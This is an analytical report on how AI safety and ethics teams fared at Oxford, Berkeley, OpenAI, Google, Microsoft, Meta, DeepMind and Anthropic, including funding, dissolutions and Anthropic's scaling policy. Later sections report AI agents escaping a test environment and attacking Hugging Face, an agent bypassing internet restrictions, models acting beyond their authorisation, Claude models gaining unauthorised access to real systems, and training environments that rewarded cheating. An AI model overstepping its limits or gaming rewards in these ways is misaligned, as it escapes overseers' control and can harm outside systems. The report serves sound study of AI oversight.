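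The spin-out also kept some of the closed institute's experience. GovAI's chief of staff was once a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute. Its board includes Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked there for many years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had dealt with the Oxford faculty.

GovAI still depends on donors, though none of them employs its staff. Its funders in 2025 included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records an Open Philanthropy grant of $2.8 million, nearly a quarter of GovAI's spending that year. It followed another grant a month earlier.

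### Berkeley and its professors

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was initially as dependent on a single donor as any of these centres. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, according to the foundation's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. That averages about $1.1 million a year. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded the centre, thought it could use $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy knew of no one else likely to provide substantial funding soon.

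The foundation was also unsure that the center would succeed. It recorded a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the foundation's technical advisers.

The center was distinctive because its leaders did not need it for a salary. Russell held a named chair in engineering, a post that normally comes with tenure, and had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Three other Berkeley professors and four from Cornell and Michigan joined him at the launch. If Berkeley had closed the center, they could have kept supervising students on the same problems in their own laboratories.

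The research also suited the department. The center works inside the university's main AI laboratory and tries to design provably beneficial AI systems, which is a computer science problem. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counts 32 papers by the center's student researchers in the year to April 2023. One project that year found a simple way to beat programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. No human player would have fallen for the winning strategy.

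Four of the center's students finished their doctorates in the same year. Computer science departments already train doctoral students, so the center could staff much of its research through its department's ordinary admissions.

In May 2023 the center was still growing, with three new postdoctoral researchers and four new affiliated professors over the year. Donations still supported it. In October 2022 it had also run its first government-funded workshop, with money from the National Science Foundation.

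Russell was still running the center seven years after its launch, so relying on one long-serving director is not always dangerous. He was a senior member of the department that housed his center, whereas Bostrom left relations with his faculty largely to others. It is unclear how well the center would manage without Russell, although the other professors would make a handover easier.

Seven years is also too short to prove much. The Global Priorities Institute closed after seven years, and the Future of Humanity Institute was doing well at the same age, in 2012.

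### Relationship, fit, posts and money

The same Oxford faculty treated the two institutes very differently. Their cases don't establish whether personal relations or academic fit mattered more, because the Global Priorities Institute had the advantage in both. The Cambridge centre works on an unusual subject with people from many disciplines, and it has lasted since 2012. An awkward academic fit therefore doesn't by itself force a centre to close, though Cambridge's senior founders may have made up for it.

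Permanent posts are probably the best protection of the four, because a hiring freeze would take decades to empty a centre led by tenured professors. The evidence is thin, since only the Berkeley centre began with several such posts. The remedy is also hard to copy, because a department that will give permanent jobs to people in a new field already values that field. The posts may therefore partly reflect a good relationship that would have protected the centre anyway.

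Funding explains less of the difference in these centres' outcomes than one might expect. The Future of Humanity Institute declined despite its large grant, while the Berkeley centre grew after starting with less money than its founder wanted. Funding may have determined what happened to the Global Priorities Institute, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Universities also close interdisciplinary institutes that have nothing to do with AI. In February 2026, University College London announced that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies, an arts and humanities hub, that July. The university considered the institute financially unsustainable in its existing form, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026). Some AI safety centres would therefore have closed even if every faculty had liked their work. To estimate how many,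 researchers would need a much larger sample of ordinary research institutes, matched by age, size and source of funds.

For a team already in trouble with its faculty, leaving as GovAI did looks better than waiting, provided the team still has staff and donors when it goes. GovAI had both when it left, but its parent institute waited too long.

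## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

The governance team could leave Oxford because a charity could supply most of what it needed from the university. A technical team inside an AI company can't leave as easily, because the company owns the models the team studies and the chips that run them. OpenAI has had four well-known teams working on the dangers or wider effects of advanced AI. It dissolved three between May 2024 and early 2026. The Financial Times reported that it disbanded the fourth in July 2026, but OpenAI denies this.

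### From charity to business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. Co-founder Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its early years. The founders soon decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract talented staff and raise enough money to develop competitive AI. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk wanted to control this entity and the other founders objected. Musk left the board in 2018. Microsoft was investing by 2019 (Fortune, 2026).

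Losing Musk probably made outside investors more important to OpenAI, but the plan for a for-profit arm predated his departure. Musk later sued, arguing that OpenAI had broken its commitment to remain a charity. At the trial in May 2026, a defence lawyer pointed out that he had joined many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before he left the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury rejected his claims without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken that commitment.

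The charity's board had authority over the for-profit business and could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 it fired Sam Altman from that job. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who co-led the Superalignment team, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, and Altman was back in his job within a week. Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. He and several other directors involved then left the board.

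Tasha McCauley, a director when the board fired Altman, testified in 2026 that the board had not been confident it knew enough to make informed decisions, according to Courthouse News. Her complaint was about the information reaching the board, and it is not evidence that the directors fired Altman over a particular safety decision. The outcome still mattered for the safety teams because the board was the only body with formal power to overrule the company's managers, and its attempt to do so had failed within days.

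Investors gained a larger formal share of OpenAI in 2025. In late 2024 they had put in $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The 2025 restructuring left the charity with a 26% stake, Microsoft with 27%, and employees and other investors with the rest.

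OpenAI also dropped the last reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. Earlier versions had all mentioned either safe AI or benefiting humanity "safely". The new one commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, benefits everyone. OpenAI said the new wording did not change its goal. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits at Tufts University, thought the omission would make it hard to hold the boards responsible for safety. But the old wording had given the teams little protection, since OpenAI dissolved both Superalignment and AGI Readiness while its published filings still mentioned safety.

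### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The usual way to make a model behave well relies on people judging its answers. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that this method will fail once models become too capable for people to supervise.

The team planned to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. It first had to find ways for AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. It also planned to search models automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in their internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to misbehave and check that its methods caught them. The plan needed a great many chips, so a shortage of computing power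 threatened the whole project.

The 20% pledge was weaker than it sounded. It covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured, a fixed amount whose share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. It was also unclear who would get it. OpenAI opened its announcement by linking the 20% to the new team, but further down it dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said that many teams should contribute. OpenAI could therefore have counted chips used elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. Kahn's sources, who said the pledge was broken, were describing what Superalignment itself received.

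Even on the looser reading, the team had no chips reserved for it. Kahn reports that it got them through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for more for new projects. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told Superalignment when its requests were turned down, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn. So a team with a four-year goal had to argue for its chips every three months, probably against teams whose results the company could use sooner.

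In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising machines smarter than themselves. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Jan Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and had reached a breaking point, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike's account isn't neutral, because he had just lost an argument with the people he was criticising. But he had co-led the team and spoke under his own name, which makes him a better witness than Kahn's anonymous sources.

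Speaking out was also risky for former staff, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed the company to take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it or even mentioned this clause. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would change its paperwork. The clause makes criticism from this period more credible. We can infer little from the silence of other former employees, who may simply have wanted to keep their shares.

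OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members, but many of the company's safety staff soon left. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by then, Fortune (2024) reported in October. Not all of them came from Superalignment, and some would have left anyway. Still, reassigning people preserves their work only if they stay and their new managers let them continue it.

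### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, advised the company's executives and board, a role he calls essentially his dream job in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. Rosie Campbell, a team member, later testified that the team was particularly concerned about a few companies gaining disproportionate power, according to Piedmont Exedra. OpenAI could plausibly be one of those companies, so the team was studying a danger that its own employer might pose.

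In October 2024 Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. He said he was leaving partly because of limits on what he could publish. Quartz reports that the economic researchers moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that the rest joined various teams. Brundage said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he planned to start or join an AI policy non-profit.

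The reason for this closure is less clear than the reason for Superalignment's. Brundage announced his departure and the end of the team together, so OpenAI may have closed the team because he was leaving, or he may have left partly because it was closing. There is also no evidence of a long fight over resources like the one Kahn described.

Campbell's departure suggests why the work was hard to absorb. She left at the end of 2024, after telling colleagues that she couldn't see a place at OpenAI for the kind of policy research she did, which had included tests for dangerous abilities and the question of whether AI systems might be sentient. The reassignment saved the work of the team's economists, who could do much the same research under a chief economist, but there was no obvious other team for someone who studied whether the company was ready for its own technology.

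### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day Murati announced her resignation and a month before AGI Readiness ended. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, led the new team. In early 2026 the company moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

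The Mission Alignment team's name is misleading. "Alignment" usually means technical work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and some press reports described the team that way, but Platformer describes its job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This could have meant checking the company's decisions against the mission, or mostly explaining the mission to staff and the public. If it was mostly explaining, the team was barely a safety institution, and its dissolution was a much smaller loss than Superalignment's. TNW leaves Mission Alignment out of a list of the safety structures that OpenAI has dismantled.

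Achiam's new post did not last long either, and he had left the company by mid-August 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

### Preparedness

The Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, and its work was the closest to OpenAI's products. Accounts differ on what happened to the team, and a wider reorganisation a few weeks earlier helps explain the disagreement.

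In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke's responsibilities had included the preparedness evaluations. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

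OpenAI gave TNW and ETV Bharat the same denial of the Financial Times report about Preparedness. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI systems, all reporting to Jain.

In its reply, OpenAI disputes the word "disbanded" more than the arrangement the newspaper described. It names people in charge of subjects, but doesn't name anyone in charge of Preparedness or say how many people still work there. The team's last known head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic, a rival AI company, only in February. He stayed at OpenAI but now works on the implications of self-improving AI, according to TNW. If nobody has replaced him and the members now work in other teams, Preparedness is a team mainly in name.

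Jain's role does count in OpenAI's favour, however. One objection to splitting up the team was that nobody would see all the risks together. If three research leaders report to the same head of safety, she can at least compare their findings, and outsiders know whom to ask. OpenAI didn't say in its statement whether she can delay a release.

Later events have not settled the dispute. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that in October 2026 three former researchers addressed an open letter to recipients including the board's Safety and Security Committee and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The bodies that review safety decisions had apparently survived, then, but the letter doesn't show how many people were still doing the assessments. For now the case looks like absorption. Without figures for staff and computing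 power, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the work was lost.

### How commercial priorities affected the teams

Competition for computing power is the best-documented way commercial priorities affected these teams. Safety experiments need the same chips that train new models and serve customers. Both Kahn's sources and Leike described a shortage at Superalignment, but it is only an inference that the chips the team was refused went to products. Managers may have given them to other research, or thought the team's proposals were weak.

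Release dates also put pressure on safety staff. In 2024 OpenAI gave staff nine days to safety-test GPT-4o before launch, according to people who spoke anonymously to Fortune. Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. A company can weaken safety testing this way without cutting jobs or budgets, because testers who run out of time leave some questions unanswered.

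Departures then made the teams easier to dissolve. Both Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended as their leaders left. The Future of Humanity Institute relied on Bostrom in a similar way, but a company can reassign a leaderless team in days. OpenAI has also had high turnover outside safety. Business Insider, as cited by TNW, counted twelve executives who left in roughly the first eight months of 2026, including the former chief operating officer. The chief revenue officer also announced her departure, after eight months in the job.

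The link with OpenAI's planned initial public offering, which could value the company at up to $1 trillion, is weaker. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the change to Preparedness as part of a restructuring. Altman had also told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. Critics infer from the timing that he counted safety work among the side quests, but no published statement confirms this. Timing is also the only evidence linking the end of AGI Readiness to the $6.6 billion investment, which came in the same season.

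Safety teams were evidently not the only ones to lose their independence when OpenAI wanted to save money and chips. In November 2026 the company also broke up its robotics team, sending the researchers to Chen and the applied and hardware staff to the organisation led by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. According to Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, the company's reason was that general-purpose models could now handle robotics tasks without a separate structure. OpenAI had also shut down Sora, its video app.

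This makes deliberate hostility to safety less likely, but the pressure is just as harmful. A successful robotics group may eventually earn money, while a successful safety group may delay a product or prevent an accident that nobody will ever know was coming. So when managers make cuts outside the core business, the safety group will find it harder to justify its share of resources, even if the managers take the risks seriously.

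### Separate and embedded teams

Soon after Superalignment ended, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman defended their approach in a reply to Leike, saying that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more work on models under development and less on theoretical approaches to future ones.

The Information reported in 2024 that several AI safety experts outside OpenAI also thought isolating Superalignment from the rest of the company's research might have been a problem from the beginning, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The fight over chips gives this view some support. Superalignment had to ask for its own chips and lost most of the arguments, whereas a safety researcher inside a large model-building team can use that team's chips. But that researcher will then mostly work on the team's problems.

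The defence is strongest for testing and improving current models, because the people doing this work need early access and can still change how engineers build the model. OpenAI has continued such work since the dissolutions. For example, it has published freely available evaluations of whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the notes it writes while solving a problem.

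It is less convincing for Superalignment, which was trying to solve a problem posed by systems that did not yet exist. Altman and Brockman described a different set of priorities and did not claim that the reassigned researchers would continue the four-year plan. That would be a reasonable choice if they thought the original plan unlikely to work, but it means OpenAI changed the purpose of the work as well as moving the people.

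The defence hardly works for AGI Readiness, because a product team has little use for research on whether its own company is becoming too powerful. Anyone who moved into such a team would have to drop the subject or pursue it against their manager's interests.

Embedding also affects who can object to a release. An embedded tester may find a problem sooner, but may report to someone whose bonus or reputation depends on launching on time. In 2024 The Information noted that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI had just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, and its first members were Altman and three other directors, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own company's safety.

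A separate team isn't necessarily independent. Superalignment had its own name, leaders and goals, but it couldn't secure its own chips. To resist commercial pressure, a team would probably need a budget that managers can't cut from quarter to quarter, and a leader who reports to someone not responsible for launching models. There is no public sign that any of the four teams had both, so their record is weak evidence against separate teams that do.

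### The pauses of 2026

Soon after the reported end of Preparedness, OpenAI showed more restraint than it had for years. In July 2026, its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then slowed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, in August over its cyber abilities. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks.

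A longer pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, news emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, as Reuters relays in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

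These decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI still had a working safety function. They were expensive because the company was preparing to sell shares and a competitor was growing quickly. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic's annual revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May 2026. If OpenAI always put commercial priorities first, it would have kept training and released the model.

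The agents' attack on Hugging Face is a much likelier cause of the pauses than the reorganisation, although the order of events seems to favour embedding. By both accounts, Preparedness still existed when the attack happened, and the pauses came after its work had moved to other teams. But the attack brought letters from members of Congress and demands for new disclosure rules, and almost any company would have become more careful after that, however its safety staff were organised.

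The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence than the training pauses. The pauses came after agents had already escaped their limits, while the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found a problem before the public could use the model, and someone with enough authority acted on the results. But OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason to act, since another public failure so soon after the attack could have put off customers and investors. A harder test would be a model with a danger that customers would not notice and only OpenAI's staff knew about.

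### Dismissals and outside assessors

In such a case, much would depend on whether staff felt free to object. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand. Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose chains of thought people cannot see.

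OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they lost their jobs. OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs, and suspected the three of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. It says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising concerns. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives both accounts, including Balesni's statement that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

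In its note in Financial Express, OpenAI refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter, but doesn't say what it was. Without evidence of that breach, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Some known facts count in the company's favour. Balesni could share his concerns in a channel that included the chief scientist, and raise them with a senior executive and a board member. OpenAI's research leaders also said they agreed with the aim of keeping models open to monitoring.

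The dismissals may discourage other staff, even if they were justified. Korbak told the newspaper that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI says it encourages such debate. Like Oxford, OpenAI controlled its researchers' employment contracts, so it did not need to dissolve a team to end these researchers' work there.

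OpenAI has less power over outside researchers, whom it can't reassign or dismiss from their own organisations, but it still decides what they may see and publish. It has run a pilot in which researchers from Redwood and METR, another non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside the company to assess its safety measures. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the pilot findings that METR could share. In October, OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

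## Safety and ethics teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI may not be typical of AI companies, since few others have had a failed attempt to remove the chief executive and a change of legal structure within two years. The older cases at Google, Microsoft and Meta mostly concern AI ethics teams, which worked on problems such as bias and privacy in existing products, not on catastrophic risks. They are still a useful comparison because these companies had the same powers over their staff as OpenAI did.

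### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, Gebru was in a dispute with her managers over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She had also questioned the company's treatment of Black employees. In December, she said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned, according to Fortune (2021).

Mitchell then ran an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google Fires Another AI Ethics Leader* (2021). Google locked Mitchell out of her email in January and dismissed her on 19 February 2021, within three months of her fellow leader Gebru's departure. Engadget's *Google has fired another AI ethics leader* reports that Google accused Mitchell of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data.

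Google continued its AI ethics work and announced a restructuring of the teams the day before it dismissed Mitchell. Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, took charge of a new centre for responsible AI, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*. This would have looked like an expansion on an organisation chart, but the two people best known for criticising Google's technology no longer worked there.

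It is hard to tell how much the paper contributed to either departure. Google cited Mitchell's handling of data, not her opinions, much as OpenAI did with its three researchers in 2026. Companies have good reason to have rules protecting confidential information, but those rules also cover employees who collect evidence against the company, so a determined critic is likely to break one eventually.

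### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They tried to make sure that Microsoft's product designs reflected its AI principles. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven people on the team. 80 Level reports that Microsoft reassigned most of the others, and that a vice-president, John Montgomery, assured those who remained that the team was "evolving". On 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned in a Zoom meeting that Microsoft was closing the team.

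Microsoft closed its AI ethics team as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts, but the team had lost more than three-quarters of its members before those cuts were announced in January 2023, so cost-cutting is probably not the full explanation. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, the team had been identifying risks in Microsoft's plans to build OpenAI's technology into its products quickly. Mackie (2023), in *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft*, relays Platformer's finding that the main cause was pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers faster. The commercial motive is clearer here than in most of OpenAI's own reorganisations.

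Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules on AI. Current and former employees told Platformer that without the team, nobody was dedicated to applying those rules to product design (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*).

Meta broke up two such teams, including its Responsible Innovation team, which considered the possible harms of Meta's products. It closed that team in September 2022. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that a vice-president had promoted the team's work only a year earlier.

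In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019. Verdict reports that most members moved to the generative AI group, which Meta had created that February to develop products, and the rest to AI infrastructure. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*, Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Like Superalignment, the team was absorbed into other groups, and how much of its work survived depended on new managers whose main job was to release AI products.

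Both companies were expanding their AI products when they did this, so there was more for an ethics team to examine.

### DeepMind's attempt at independence

DeepMind's managers sought more independence from Google by negotiating with Alphabet, Google's parent company, over options that included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

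The AI governance team left Oxford that same year. Oxford lost a research group that did not fit its rules, while Alphabet would have loosened its control over one of the world's leading AI laboratories. A host has more reason to keep a team whose work is valuable to it, but also more reason to stop that team from leaving.

DeepMind's AGI safety group, which studies how to keep very capable AI systems under human control, stayed inside a Google subsidiary. DeepMind has adopted a policy similar to Anthropic's for managing catastrophic risks.

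The group's position within Google became less certain in August 2026. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as chief executive and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day control, reporting directly to Google's chief executive, but did not receive Hassabis's former title. In *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan (2026) reports that several engineers feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

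Nolan reports no cuts to safety research. But DeepMind was under strong pressure to move faster, because Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates and the lab's best released model trailed several competitors. If Google ever asked the safety group to give way to a launch, DeepMind would no longer have its own chief executive to argue the group's case.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the best counterexample to OpenAI's record. Seven people founded it in 2021, and it has kept its alignment teams. By late 2026 it was moving more staff into alignment work, but it had also withdrawn the promise that most firmly limited its own development.

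That promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that Anthropic first published in September 2023. If a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards ready. If it did not have them in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains.

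Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match those competitors' safety measures before going ahead. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

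These conditions leave out a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may well be the usual situation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it released the new version of its policy. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds did less than the company had hoped to persuade governments and competitors to act. The American government had also come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if careful companies paused alone, the developers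 with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company's press statement, reported by Firstpost, more bluntly cited "heightened competition".

The argument about competitors has some merit, but any company in a race could use it to avoid any burdensome promise. Anthropic also credits the old policy with making it develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. Under that policy, it could not launch certain models without them. Anthropic has published its new safety goals, but they are not binding.

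Non-binding goals can still get results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one in October 2026, nearly three months early, when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. But that goal did not require Anthropic to hold back a product, which the old pledge could have done.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Critics asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In the company's defence, it had always described the policy as open to revision. It could also have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, whereas changing the policy openly at least let outsiders see what they had lost.

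The new version also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and show staff an unredacted copy. If it decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report supporting that decision. The policy also retains an older promise not to use agreements that stop employees from raising safety concerns in public, the kind of restriction that embarrassed OpenAI in 2024.

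### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the trust to give people with no financial stake in the company power over its board. The trust owns a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. It is supposed to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health.

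The trust's powers are mostly indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei. It would have to install directors willing to do so. The trust also had no veto over the February policy change, because the board approves such changes "in consultation with" the trustees. An April update let the trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. That makes it easier for the trust to learn of a danger but does not let it stop a model.

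Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which examines the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

OpenAI's board had clear authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but had to reinstate him within days because the staff sided with him. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty, and the founders and staff would also have a formal way to defeat it. The arrangement gives better protection against outside investors, who cannot outvote the founders however many shares they buy. For now it mainly protects the founders' judgement, which helps safety work only as long as the founders value that work.

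### Slowing down by choice

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but an outside tester's system had mistakenly given them internet access. Anthropic then paused outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the pauses.

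Before Claude's unauthorized actions, Anthropic had argued that it had no immediate need to pause while it followed its own safety rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Anthropic also disclosed in August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was temporary, began in April and was not a response to the incidents. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Product teams also stopped developing most new features during this period. This was expensive, but security protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public, so the decision is only modest evidence that Anthropic puts safety before sales.

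Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments, also in April, is stronger evidence. The company was producing these environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its staff could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. It stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair, although no public scandal had forced it to. The repairs were imperfect because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account.

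In November 2026 Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided that they needed better security and alignment than it could yet provide. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

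Anthropic's delay was close to what the abandoned pledge would have required, but it was voluntary. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as a sign that the company would not slow down alone, yet it did within weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable".

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only on 19 November, and their price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is weak evidence, because the price may have risen for other reasons. The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appeared to. METR had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, so even after losing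 six weeks it could still be moving faster than in 2025.

### Useful teams and teams that object

Perhaps companies keep teams whose work improves the product and drop those that can only object to it. Meta's Responsible Innovation team fits this explanation well, because its job was to find problems with Meta's products. So do the departures of Google's two ethics leaders and the end of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, whose research on the company's own power had no obvious use in a product.

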